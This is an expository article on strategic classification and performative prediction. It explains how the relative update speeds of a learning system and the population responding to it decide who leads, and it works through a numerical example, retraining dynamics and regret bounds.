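# Update speed and who leads between a learning system and the people who respond to it

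## What does it mean for a model or a population to lead?

Banks, email providers and online platforms use predictive models to make decisions about people, and they retrain those models as new data come in. People adapt too. Loan applicants learn what raises a credit score, and spammers learn what gets through a filter. Each side's adjustment changes the situation the other faces. Where the process settles depends on what the two sides want, how fast each adjusts, and whether either takes the other's reaction into account. Game theorists call a side that does so the leader and the other side the follower.

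Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every two hours, while spammers rework their messages once a week. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives this example with slightly looser numbers. The filter in use when a spammer writes a message hardly matters, because the provider will replace it about eighty times before the spammer's next rewrite. The week's clicks depend on the filter that the provider trains on the new messages. The spammers therefore lead and the provider follows. A spammer who understands this picks the messages that will result in the most favourable filter, even if other messages would get past the current one more easily.

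If the speeds are reversed, the provider leaves each filter in place for many months, and spammers have time to find whatever gets past it. The provider does best to judge a candidate filter by how it will perform once spammers have found the gaps, so the provider has the chance to lead. Both versions have a *timescale separation*, meaning that one side adjusts so much faster than the other that it has nearly finished reacting before the other moves again. An *epoch* is the period between two consecutive updates of the slower side, and τ is the number of updates the faster side makes in that period. In the first version, an epoch lasts a week and τ is 84.

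Spam filtering has long looked like this kind of contest. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes how spammers answered the first filters that scanned message text by putting stray punctuation and HTML comments in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the clutter and counted it as further evidence of spam. One remedy Fawcett proposed was simply to speed up the deployment cycle, so as to adapt faster than the adversary. Google says that machine learning on user feedback makes it easier for Gmail to adapt quickly, and Microsoft's *Anti-spam protection FAQ* describes analysts capturing a new variant of spam and updating the filters afterwards. Both companies are describing a provider that reacts to what spammers have already sent. Speed has a less obvious side, though: a provider that becomes much faster than the spammers also gives them the chance to lead. (Whether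 that hurts the provider is a separate matter, and in some settings it does not.)

### Best responses, the Nash point and the two Stackelberg outcomes

The *learner* is whoever trains and deploys the model, and the *population* is the people who respond to it. The learner chooses the model's parameter θ, which in practice may be a long list of numbers. The population chooses its aggregate action μ; for spammers, μ could stand for the length of their emails and the kinds of words in them. The learner's loss L(μ, θ) is the average prediction error of model θ on the data the population produces when it takes action μ. The population's loss R(μ, θ) measures how badly people fare; for spammers, it falls as clicks rise. The situation is a game because each loss depends on both choices.

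A *best response* is the action that minimises one side's loss when the other side's action is held fixed. The population's best response to the model θ is μ_BR(θ), and the learner's best response to the population's action μ is θ_BR(μ). We assume, as Zrnic and colleagues do, that each best response is unique. We can then distinguish three outcomes.

- At a *Nash point*, μ = μ_BR(θ) and θ = θ_BR(μ). Neither side can lower its loss by changing its own action alone.
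- At the *learner-led outcome*, the learner picks the θ that minimises L(μ_BR(θ), θ), and the population best responds.
- At the *population-led outcome*, the population picks the μ that minimises R(μ, θ_BR(μ)), and the learner best responds.

The last two are *Stackelberg equilibria*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A *leader* chooses its action by anticipating the other side's reaction, and a *follower* best responds to what the leader chose. The leader's formula differs from an ordinary best response only in that the other side's action changes with the leader's own. The leader does at least as well as at a Nash point, because it could always choose its Nash action and get the Nash reaction. The follower may do better or worse than at a Nash point.

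A side leads in this sense only if it is *anticipating*, meaning that it measures or predicts the other side's reaction and takes it into account when optimising. A side is *naive* if it reduces its loss as if the other's current action were fixed. Moving slowly gives a provider the chance to lead, but a naive provider does not lead even if it moves slowly or first.

Most of the theory begins with the learner as the leader. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, lays out the usual order of moves in *strategic classification*, the study of models whose subjects can alter their features to get a better result. The learner commits to a decision rule and announces it without seeing the person's features. The person then sees the rule and reports the features that maximise the value of the result minus the cost of changing the features. The value may be the score itself or just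 whether it passes a threshold, and the cost usually grows with the distance between true and reported features. In the basic version, changing the features does not change the true outcome. For example, an applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise a score is no more likely to repay.

This order of moves assumes that people have finished reacting before the learner evaluates its rule. Zrnic and colleagues object that this fixes in advance who leads, when that depends on how often each side updates.

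### Stable models and optimal models

A learner who doesn't know about Stackelberg games will usually just retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalised this practice in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. In *repeated retraining*, which they call repeated risk minimisation, the learner deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, deploys that one, and so on.

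The procedure stops at a *performatively stable* model, which is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss once people's reactions to it are counted. To compare the two, the learner has to evaluate each model on the data that model would produce, which is much harder than checking a single model against the data at hand. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) likens stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates contains no evidence against it, even when a better model exists.

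If the population best responds, the data distribution D(θ) is the one that μ_BR(θ) produces. Performative stability then corresponds exactly to a Nash point, and performative optimality to the learner-led outcome. To see the first equivalence, take a performatively stable model θ and let μ = μ_BR(θ). The population is best responding by construction, and the learner is too, because stability means that θ minimises the loss on the data that μ produces. So (μ, θ) is a Nash point. Conversely, at any Nash point μ equals μ_BR(θ) and θ is optimal for the resulting data, so θ is stable. The second equivalence follows directly from the definitions, because a performatively optimal θ and the learner-led outcome both minimise L(μ_BR(θ), θ). Perdomo and colleagues state the second equivalence for strategic classification. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) state both in *On the Computational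 Complexity of Performative Prediction*. They use the first to prove that, once the data depend strongly enough on the model, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

People's reactions to a model are not always best responses. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. The borrower's default is a reaction to the model, but nobody chose it to minimise a loss. Stability and optimality still make sense in this case, but describing it as a two-player game requires adding a second player. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, add an artificial one whose score is highest when its move equals the reaction to the first player's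 prediction. The Nash equilibria of this game are the stable predictions when both players move simultaneously, and the outcome is the optimal prediction when the predictor moves first. The artificial player has no interests of its own, however, so an outcome in which the population leads would mean little.

Some problems have no stable model. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, even though ½ is performatively optimal.

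### A small numerical example

Let each person have a true feature x₀, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, and let the true outcome be y = x₀. For example, y could be creditworthiness relative to the average. Everyone can shift their feature by the same amount μ, so the learner observes x = x₀ + μ and predicts θx. This set-up combines the shifted feature and squared loss from Zrnic and colleagues' linear regression example with the cost of shifting from one of their simulations, simplified here to a single feature without noise.

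The prediction error is y − θx = (1 − θ)x₀ − θμ. Squaring it and averaging over the population removes the cross term, because x₀ has mean 0. With the customary factor of one half, the learner's loss is

L(μ, θ) = ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²].

The first term is the cost of giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the cost of being fooled by the shift. People want a high score. A shift of μ raises everybody's score by μθ and costs ½μ², so

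R(μ, θ) = ½μ² − μθ.

A negative R means that people gain from shifting. Much of the example depends on the simplifying assumption that the learner cannot add a constant to its prediction. If it could, it would subtract the common shift and predict perfectly, so μ represents manipulation that the learner cannot cleanly undo.

If people did not inflate the feature, the learner would set θ = 1 and have no loss. The derivative of R with respect to μ is μ − θ, which is zero at μ_BR(θ) = θ, so people inflate the feature more when the learner puts more weight on it. The derivative of L with respect to θ is −(1 − θ) + μ²θ, which is zero at θ_BR(μ) = 1/(1 + μ²), so the learner's best weight falls as people inflate the feature more.

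The three outcomes follow by substitution. At the Nash point both best responses hold, μ = θ and θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so θ³ + θ = 1. A leading learner substitutes μ = θ into its loss and minimises ½[(1 − θ)² + θ⁴], which gives 2θ³ + θ = 1. A leading population substitutes θ = 1/(1 + μ²) into R and minimises ½μ² − μ/(1 + μ²), which gives μ(1 + μ²)² = 1 − μ². Each equation has one relevant solution.

| Outcome | Population's shift μ | Learner's weight θ | Learner's loss L | Population's loss R |
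|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash point | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.159 | −0.233 |
| Learner-led | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.145 | −0.174 |
| Population-led | 0.492 | 0.805 | 0.097 | −0.275 |

If people best respond to every model, repeated retraining from θ = 1 produces the weights 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.610, 0.729 and so on, which approach 0.682 from alternating sides. The fourth model, with weight 0.610, is very close to the best the learner can do, with a loss of 0.145 after people have reacted. Retraining still replaces it with 0.729, because that weight has a loss of only 0.136 on the data the fourth model generates. Once people adjust to the new weight, the loss is 0.178.

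When the learner leads, it avoids this by accepting a worse fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in a model's loss into *learning*, the change measured on the present data, and *steering*, the further change that comes from moving the data. Lowering the weight from its Nash value of 0.682 to 0.590 raises the loss on the present data by about 0.006, which is the only change a naive learner takes into account. The lower weight also makes shifting less worthwhile for the population, and the smaller shift reduces the loss by about 0.020.

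For the same reason, the learner-led outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. If people stayed at μ = 0.590, the learner could lower its loss to 0.129 by raising θ to 0.742. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) calls the leader's solution a Nash equilibrium in an appendix, but it generally is not one.

When the population leads, it is the side that holds back. At a weight of 0.805, people could lower R from −0.275 to −0.324 by raising their shift from 0.492 to 0.805, but only until the next retraining. The learner would then cut the weight to 0.607, and R would rise to −0.164 if people kept the larger shift. Holding the shift at 0.492 keeps the feature informative enough for the learner to leave the weight at 0.805. The learner's loss is then 0.097, lower than the 0.145 it gets by leading.

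## Why does the slower side get the chance to lead, and when does it miss it?

In the spam example with weekly rewrites, the filter comes close to its best response long before the spammers next change their wording. Here x is the slower side's action (the wording), y is the faster side's action (the filter), f(x, y) is the slower side's loss, and r(x) is the faster side's best response to x. The spammers spend most of the week facing a filter close to r(x), so their loss over the week is close to f(x, r(x)).

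A leader minimises this quantity. In a textbook Stackelberg game, the leader can count on a reaction because it moves first and cannot take its move back. Timescale separation lets the slower side count on a reaction too, without any formal order of moves. The provider cannot do the same, because the spammers will not react to what it does on Tuesday morning until the following week at the earliest. Zrnic and colleagues conclude that the slower side does best to steer towards the outcome in which it leads, but whether it does so depends on how it learns.

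### The direct term and the reaction term

Suppose the slower side improves its action in small downhill steps. A small change in x affects f(x, r(x)) directly, and also through the faster side's reaction. The chain rule gives the total derivative:

d/dx f(x, r(x)) = D₁f + D₂f · r′(x)

The *direct term* D₁f is the slope of the slower side's loss in its own action x, with the faster side's action y held fixed. The *reaction term* D₂f · r′(x) is the slope of that same loss in y, multiplied by the slope of the faster side's best response r(x).

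The slope r′(x) depends only on the faster side's loss, g. At a best response, the derivative of g with respect to y is zero, and it has to stay zero as x changes, which gives r′(x) = −D₂₁g / D₂₂g. So the faster side reacts strongly if x has a large effect on the derivative of g with respect to y (D₂₁g), and weakly if g curves sharply around the best response (D₂₂g). *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) builds the leader's learning rule from this formula.

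A naive side follows D₁f and leaves out the reaction term, so it stops moving when D₁f = 0. By then the faster side is at its best response too. If each side's loss has a single minimum in its own action, as in the numerical example, that pair of actions is a Nash point. An anticipating side stops where D₁f and the reaction term sum to zero. Neither condition depends on speed, so a slower learner takes smaller or rarer steps but stops in the same place.

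Some engineers leave out the reaction term on purpose. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats two parts of a reinforcement-learning system as leader and follower. Computing the reaction term would require second-order information about the follower's loss, which is hard to get in a large neural network, so the method keeps only the direct term and makes the leader learn more slowly. The promised convergence is to a first-order stationary point, where D₁f = 0, the condition for a Nash point. Even if the follower tracks its best response very well, the leader's update doesn't account for how that response would change if the leader changed.

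### Four cases in the numerical example

The losses in the numerical example are L = ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²] and R = ½μ² − μθ, with best responses θ = 1/(1 + μ²) and μ = θ.

When the learner is slow, its direct term is −(1 − θ) + μ²θ. A larger shift raises the learner's loss at the rate μθ², and people increase their shift one for one with the weight, so the reaction term is also μθ². When the population is slow, its direct term is μ − θ. A higher weight lowers the population's loss at the rate μ, and a larger shift changes the learner's best weight at the rate −2μ/(1 + μ²)². The two minus signs cancel, so the reaction term is 2μ²/(1 + μ²)². Setting the relevant slope to zero, with the faster side at its best response, gives four cases.

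| Slower side | Slope it follows | Condition at rest | Shift μ | Weight θ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, naive | direct term | θ³ + θ = 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 | Nash point |
| Learner, anticipating | both terms | 2θ³ + θ = 1 | 0.590 | 0.590 | Learner-led |
| Population, naive | direct term | μ³ + μ = 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 | Nash point |
| Population, anticipating | both terms | μ(1 + μ²)² = 1 − μ² | 0.492 | 0.805 | Population-led |

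When both sides are naive, the process settles at the same point whether the learner or the population is slower.

The table gives the final positions but not the paths. Suppose people best respond to every model, and the learner starts at θ = 1 and repeatedly moves by 0.2 times the slope it follows. A naive learner goes through the weights 0.8, 0.738, 0.710 and 0.696 on its way to 0.682. An anticipating learner reaches 0.6 after one step and then slowly approaches 0.590. The naive learner stops at the Nash point because the slope it follows is zero there, but the reaction term is 0.318, so lowering the weight further would still reduce its loss after people react. The population's reaction term at the same point is 0.434, and a slow population would likewise gain by shifting less.

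### How a slow side can measure the reaction

A side can account for the other's reaction by waiting for the other to adjust before measuring its own loss. It doesn't need to know the other side's loss function, although the formula for r′(x) may suggest that it does. Suppose the learner is at the Nash point and tries two nearby weights, 0.63 and 0.73. If it measures its loss immediately, before people change their shift from 0.682, the loss is about 0.161 at both weights, which gives no reason to prefer either. If it keeps each weight in place until people have adjusted, the loss is 0.147 at the lower weight and 0.178 at the higher one. The second pair of measurements includes the reaction term, even though the learner has never seen R.

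*Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. Each side continually wobbles its own action slightly and drifts in the direction that lowers its measured cost. Only the tuning of the equations differs between runs. If the follower has time to settle within a single wobble of the leader's action, the leader's measurements include the follower's reaction, and the pair approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium. Otherwise, the pair approaches the Nash equilibrium.

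In their simplest test, the leader's cost is ½x² + 2xy and the follower's is ½(y − 2x + 1.5)². With similar settings for both sides, the actions settle near the Nash equilibrium, x = 0.6 and y = −0.3. Making the follower adapt about a thousand times faster moves them to the Stackelberg equilibrium, x = 0.33 and y = −0.83, and the leader's cost falls from −0.18 to −0.5. Whether the leader picks up the follower's reaction depends on how long each of its trials lasts compared with the time the follower takes to settle. A learner that changes its model only once a year may still miss the reaction if it chooses each year's model from a one-day test.

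People seem able to pick up a reaction in this way without being told there is one. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) describes an experiment in which 20 people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on a machine's, which they could not see. The machine was naive throughout. It followed the gradient of its own cost and took the person's current action as given. The experimenters varied only how fast it did so, using seven rates in random order.

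At the slowest rate, the participants' typical actions were statistically distinguishable from the outcome in which the human leads, but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, they were distinguishable from the Nash equilibrium, but not from the outcome in which the human leads. Chasnov and colleagues note that this shift would not have occurred if the participants had also adapted by gradient descent, because changing the rates does not move the points at which two such learners stop. The shift probably occurred because a person who moves the mouse and watches the bar measures the total effect when the machine is fast, but only the direct effect when it is slow. However, the participants had an unusually good signal, because they controlled one number and saw the result continuously. A loan applicant may get one decision every few months and never learn what a different application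 would have led to.

### Why retraining does not lead

A learner that retrains in the standard way once a year, on data from people who have long since adapted to the current model, is slow but still naive, because each round amounts to solving D₁f = 0 with people's behaviour held fixed. Retraining jumps straight to the solution, whereas the naive learner in the table moves only a little towards it at each step.

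In the example, each round replaces θ with 1/(1 + θ²). The slope of this map at the Nash point is −2θ³, or about −0.64, so each round shrinks a small error to about 0.64 of its size and reverses its sign. When the weight is slightly too high, people respond with a larger shift, which makes the feature less informative, and the next model gives it too little weight. The weights 0.8, 0.610 and 0.729 from the sequence above are 0.118 too high, 0.073 too low and 0.047 too high.

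The general convergence theorem for retraining, due to Perdomo and colleagues, relies on the same kind of shrinkage. It involves three constants:

- ε limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
- γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves in the model's parameters.

If ε < γ/β, a round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a unique stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that convergence is not guaranteed without the assumptions.

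A learner can converge to a stable model that differs from the one it would choose if it led. Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between the two models by 2εL/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. Like the reaction term, the numerator combines how much people's behaviour moves with how much the learner's loss depends on it. A naive learner therefore gives up little by not leading if people barely react, or if their reactions barely affect its loss.

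*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) works out cases at both extremes. In the first, the learner predicts a number z by θ under squared loss, and its prediction moves the mean of z to m + aθ, with a below 1. Retraining stops when θ equals the mean. At that point, a slight shift in the mean doesn't change the loss to first order, so the reaction term is zero and the stable model is also optimal. In the second case, the prediction also affects the spread of z, making its standard deviation s + bθ. Retraining doesn't account for this effect on the spread, and the stable model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by a fraction b²/(1 − a)². If b = 1 − a, for example, the stable model has twice the best achievable loss.

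Kabra and Patel's remedy is to add a penalty on large θ when retraining. In the running example, adding ½ · 0.348 · θ² to the loss changes the retraining rule to θ = 1/(1.348 + μ²), which settles at 0.590, exactly the learner-led outcome. The penalty replaces the reaction term that ordinary retraining leaves out. Its strength is hard to choose because the correct value depends on how people react, and Kabra and Patel acknowledge that their version needs good estimates of the problem's parameters. A learner that uses those estimates is anticipating people's reactions, even though its routine still looks like ordinary retraining.

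### Why zero-sum games mislead

Most work on learning in Stackelberg games has focused on zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. This can leave the impression that a fast opponent is all a leader needs, which is largely true in zero-sum games because the follower's loss is g = −f. When the follower is at its best response, D₂g = 0, so D₂f = 0 too. The reaction term then disappears, however strongly the follower reacts, and a naive slow side follows the correct slope even though it ignores that reaction.

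In the game f(x, y) = 2xy − ½x² − ½y², the slow side chooses x to minimise f and the fast side chooses y to maximise it. The fast side's best response is y = 2x, which gives f = 1.5x², so a leader would choose x = 0. The pair (0, 0) is not a Nash point, because with y held at 0 the slow side's loss is −½x², which it could lower by moving in either direction. But a slow side that ignores the fast side's response still ends up there, because its direct gradient, 2y − x, equals 3x once the fast side has responded, and this is also the slope of 1.5x². If both sides follow their gradients continuously and at equal speed, they circle the point forever. If the maximising side is faster by any margin they spiral in, and if it is slower they spiral out. So in this game the relative speeds decide the result, even though neither side anticipates the other.

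The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this for zero-sum games: if the follower is sufficiently faster and both sides start close enough to a suitable Stackelberg equilibrium, plain gradient steps by both converge to it exponentially fast. Much of the interest came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Fiez and colleagues discuss a training method in which the second network takes several steps for every step of the first, and report that it seems to work better than equal speeds.

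Two recent methods for training language models on preferences pair a slow leader with a fast follower. In the best small-model run in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the follower learns five times as fast as the leader. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses the same pairing to search for comparisons that preference models get wrong. In both methods, the two players push a single objective in opposite directions, so the leader can safely ignore the reaction term.

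A learner and the population it makes decisions about seldom have directly opposed goals. Spammers want clicks and students want to be admitted, and any damage to the model's accuracy is a side effect. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) distinguish an adversary, who would change its features in whatever way hurts the classifier most, from a strategic person, who changes them in whatever way helps that person most. In the numerical example, people stop shifting when the cost of a further shift outweighs the higher score. The learner's loss is still rising with the shift at that point, so the reaction term is not zero, and a learner that leaves it out does worse.

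### What the two-timescale theorems prove

Fiez and colleagues analyse a slow leader and a fast follower in general games as well as zero-sum ones. The leader updates using the total derivative, which accounts for the follower's response. Both sides may have noisy estimates of their slopes, and both reduce their step sizes over time, but the leader's shrink faster, so the ratio of its step size to the follower's goes to zero. The target is a *local* Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change in the leader's action helps the leader once the follower has reacted, though a distant action could still be better.

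If the follower plays its exact best response at every step, the leader reaches such a point with probability one under suitable smoothness and noise conditions, even if the game is not zero-sum. The leader is then descending f(x, r(x)), which depends only on its own action.

When the follower also learns by gradient steps, the guarantees depend on the type of game. In zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues prove that the pair converges to a local Stackelberg equilibrium with probability one, provided that each side's process has a stable resting point to converge to. In general games, they prove convergence to the stable resting points of the joint process. These include the stable Stackelberg equilibria, but they warn that there can also be stable points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, and that the process may cycle without the convergence assumptions. A separate result shows that a pair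 converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the right local stability if it starts close enough.

So even for a leader that accounts for the reaction, the guarantee is weaker in general games than in zero-sum games. The theorems give no guarantee for a naive slow leader in a general game, and the four cases above show why none is possible.

### Low regret by one standard and high regret by another

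In practice, a learner often judges its models by their past performance instead of by derivatives. The usual standard is *external regret*, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret rule drives the average external regret to zero. This standard is naive because it holds people's past behaviour fixed, even though they were responding to the models in use and might have responded differently to another model.

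*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong et al., 2017) instead uses *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the learner's total loss with the total loss the best single model would have had if people had responded to that model all along. A learner that leads would commit to that model.

Chen and colleagues prove that the two standards can be strongly incompatible. They construct a case in which every sequence of classifiers with vanishing average external regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and vice versa. The case has four kinds of email, and senders can alter an email's features by a small fixed amount. The learner chooses between two classifiers, A and B. Both kinds of regret depend on the share of emails each classifier misclassifies, which varies with the classifier the senders have adapted to.

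| | Senders adapted to A | Senders adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Error rate of B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A learner that always uses A has an error rate of 0.20, and one that always uses B has 0.25, so a leader would commit to A. But B has a lower error rate than A in both columns. Suppose the learner uses A in a share p of the rounds. Its average external regret is 0.15p, because B would have made fewer errors on the emails that senders had adapted to A. Its average Stackelberg regret is 0.05(1 − p), because the error rate in each round with B is 0.05 higher than it would have been under a commitment to A. The two regrets can't both be zero, because the first is zero only when p = 0 and the second only when p = 1.

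B is performatively stable and A is performatively optimal. A provider that tests its filters by replaying last week's messages through the alternatives measures external regret. If it uses A, the replay will show that B would have cut the error rate from 20% to 5%. The provider switches to B, the senders adapt, and the error rate settles at 25%. Replaying the new messages then seems to confirm the decision, since A would have misclassified 90% of them.

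Chen and colleagues designed their case to make the conflict as stark as possible, but the numerical example has a milder one. A learner that stays at the Nash weight of 0.682 has no external regret and a Stackelberg regret of 0.014 per round. Committing to 0.590 instead eliminates the Stackelberg regret but brings an external regret of 0.016 per round, because a higher weight would have fitted the data better.

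A learner can achieve low Stackelberg regret if it uses a method designed to do so. Podimata explains that if the loss after people's reaction is a convex function of the model, the learner can use standard algorithms for *bandit* problems, in which it sees only the loss of the option it tried. The numerical example meets this condition. Classification errors are harder to handle because a tiny change in the classifier can make it worthwhile for many people to change their features.

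For that case, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called Grinder. Because a sender can alter an email only so far, the learner can use one altered email to work out a region that must contain every version the sender could have submitted. Any classifier that puts the whole region on one side of its boundary would have labeled the email the same way whatever the sender did, so the learner knows that classifier's loss without deploying it. The learner still has to deploy the other classifiers to see how senders respond.

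## What happens when a classifier's owner can choose how often to retrain?

Most early work on strategic classification could not address this question because it assumed that people respond to a new model at once. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) explains that people can be treated as having already adapted to a model only if society adapts faster than the learner deploys new ones. Adaptation times vary widely. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours after navigation systems start recommending different routes, whereas a lender may wait years for applicants to learn how to respond to a credit model.

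Zrnic and colleagues have the population reconsider its action at fixed intervals instead of responding instantly, and they let the learner, which knows the interval, choose how often to update its model. They call the learner *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the population and *reactive* if it updates faster. By this definition, all the learners in the earlier literature were proactive.

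A proactive learner deploys a model, and people revise their action τ times before it deploys another. A reactive learner retrains τ times each time people act. Zrnic and colleagues let only the learner choose how often to update because they are thinking of online platforms, which have enough data and computing power to react to a change in behaviour almost immediately.

### Why rational behaviour depends on the clock

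Spammers and loan applicants don't follow a known algorithm, so Zrnic and colleagues assume only that such people do well in the long run. What counts as doing well depends on whether the people or the classifier's owner updates faster.

- Condition A1 applies when the learner is slow. Within an epoch the model θ stays fixed, and people's average loss R(μ, θ) over their τ updates must approach the lowest loss that any single action would give against θ, as τ goes to infinity.
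- Condition A2 applies when the learner is fast. Write θ_R(μ) for the model that the learner ends up with after people take action μ. People's average loss R(μ, θ_R(μ)) over T epochs must approach the lowest value of R(μ, θ_R(μ)) that any single action would give, as T goes to infinity.

A1 is ordinary external regret, which is a sensible standard here because the model stays the same while people try different actions. A2 pairs each alternative action with the model it would have led to, which makes it the population's version of Stackelberg regret.

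In the numerical example, suppose the learner currently uses the Nash weight of 0.682, and people are choosing between a shift of 0.682 and a shift of 0.492. Against the current model, the larger shift is better for them, with a loss of −0.233 compared with −0.215. If the learner retrains before people experience the result, the smaller shift is better. The larger shift still gives −0.233, but the smaller one leads the learner to raise its weight to 0.805, which lowers people's loss to −0.275.

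A2 is much harder for people to satisfy than A1. To satisfy A1, they can improve their action step by step while the model stays fixed, and gradient descent is enough if their loss is convex. To satisfy A2, they have to find out how the learner reacts, and each trial takes a whole epoch. Zrnic and colleagues note that bandit methods can do this if the set of possible actions is bounded and the loss after retraining doesn't change too abruptly with the action.

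### A slow learner can lead by trial and error

A proactive learner wants the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted, L(μ_BR(θ), θ). It cannot differentiate this function, because it doesn't know how people's best response changes with the model. Zrnic and colleagues therefore use a derivative-free method from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, which needs only one measured loss per epoch:

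1. The learner starts from its current estimate φ, picks a random direction u of length 1, and deploys the slightly altered model θ = φ + δu.
2. People revise their action τ times, and the learner measures its loss at their average action μ̄.
3. The learner changes its estimate to φ − η · (d/δ) · L(μ̄, φ + δu) · u, where d is the number of parameters and η is a step size that shrinks over time.

If the loss is positive, each step moves the estimate away from the direction the learner just tried, and the step is larger when the loss is higher. Over many epochs, the larger steps outweigh the smaller ones, and the estimate gradually moves toward lower loss.

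The numerical example has only one parameter, so u is either +1 or −1. With φ = 0.68 and δ = 0.05, the learner deploys one of the two weights it tried in the previous section, 0.73 or 0.63, and its loss after people react is 0.178 or 0.147. Dividing the loss by δ and multiplying by u gives slope estimates of 3.57 and −2.94. Their average is 0.31, which is very close to the true slope of the loss after people react. But each estimate alone is about ten times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign.

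In ordinary optimisation, the learner could remove most of this noise by evaluating two models on the same data and subtracting their losses. Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, explain why this gives a biased answer when people react. The data come from people who have adapted to the deployed model, and the other model would have produced different data. The subtraction therefore leaves only the direct term from the previous section and ignores how people react.

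Theorem 3.1 bounds the learner's total Stackelberg regret over T epochs. If L(μ_BR(θ), θ) is convex in θ, and the losses are bounded and don't change too steeply, the regret is at most of order √d · T^(3/4), plus an error term for people who have not finished reacting.

Apart from the error term, the bound on average regret shrinks to zero slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of epochs. Halving it therefore takes sixteen times as many epochs. If an epoch lasts a month, a learner that reaches a given bound after one year reaches half that bound after sixteen. Doubling the number of parameters, d, quadruples the epochs needed for the same bound. Real performance can be much better than a worst-case bound, although Zrnic and colleagues ran their one- and two-dimensional simulations for 50,000 epochs. They note that later bandit algorithms improve the dependence on T but worsen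 the dependence on d. They also note that a learner could be more efficient if it could first estimate people's best responses.

Convexity is a substantial assumption, because a loss that is convex on any fixed data set can become non-convex once people react to the model. Without it, Zrnic and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches a point where a slightly smoothed version of the loss has zero slope, provided that people's responses get ever closer to best responses over time. That point may be a local minimum, with a much better model elsewhere.

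### What if people haven't finished reacting?

The error term in Theorem 3.1 sums, over all epochs, the distance between people's average action μ̄ and their best response. It multiplies this sum by the steepest rate at which the learner's loss can change with people's action, and by the diameter of the set of possible models. If people stop the same distance short of their best response in every epoch, the term grows in proportion to T, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the average excess loss approaches zero.

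But the published term seems too small. In step 3 the learner multiplies its measured loss by d/δ, so any error in that loss grows by the same factor. The factor drops out between two lines of the proof and is missing from the theorem. Restoring it makes the requirement stricter, because people's distance from their best response must then be small compared with δ, the size of the learner's experiment.

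Suppose that in the example people get only halfway from a shift of 0.68 to their best response before the learner measures its loss. This leaves them only 0.025 away from their best response, but the losses at weights of 0.73 and 0.63 are now 0.169 and 0.154, so the average slope estimate falls from 0.31 to 0.15. If people close only half the gap in every epoch, the learner will settle near a weight of 0.628, between the Nash weight of 0.682 and the 0.590 it would choose as a true leader. The theorem's limiting statement still holds after the correction, because for any fixed number of epochs the error disappears as τ goes to infinity, leaving regret of order √d · T^(3/4).

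To get from A1 to that limit, Zrnic and colleagues need people's best response to be unique. A1 concerns only how well people do, but the learner's loss depends on which actions they take. If two very different actions suited people equally well, they could satisfy A1 with either one, or by alternating, and the learner might do well with one and badly with the other. When the best response is unique and the set of actions is bounded and closed, people whose loss is nearly minimal must be near that one action. Still, a small regret can allow a much larger error. In the example, people who are a distance e from their best response lose only ½e², so a regret of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 0.045, almost as large as the δ of 0.05 in the learner's experiment.

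### A fast learner hands over the lead, but people have to take it

A reactive learner has an easier task because it doesn't have to predict what people will do next. It can run ordinary gradient descent on the current data, as long as it gets arbitrarily close to its best response within an epoch as τ grows.

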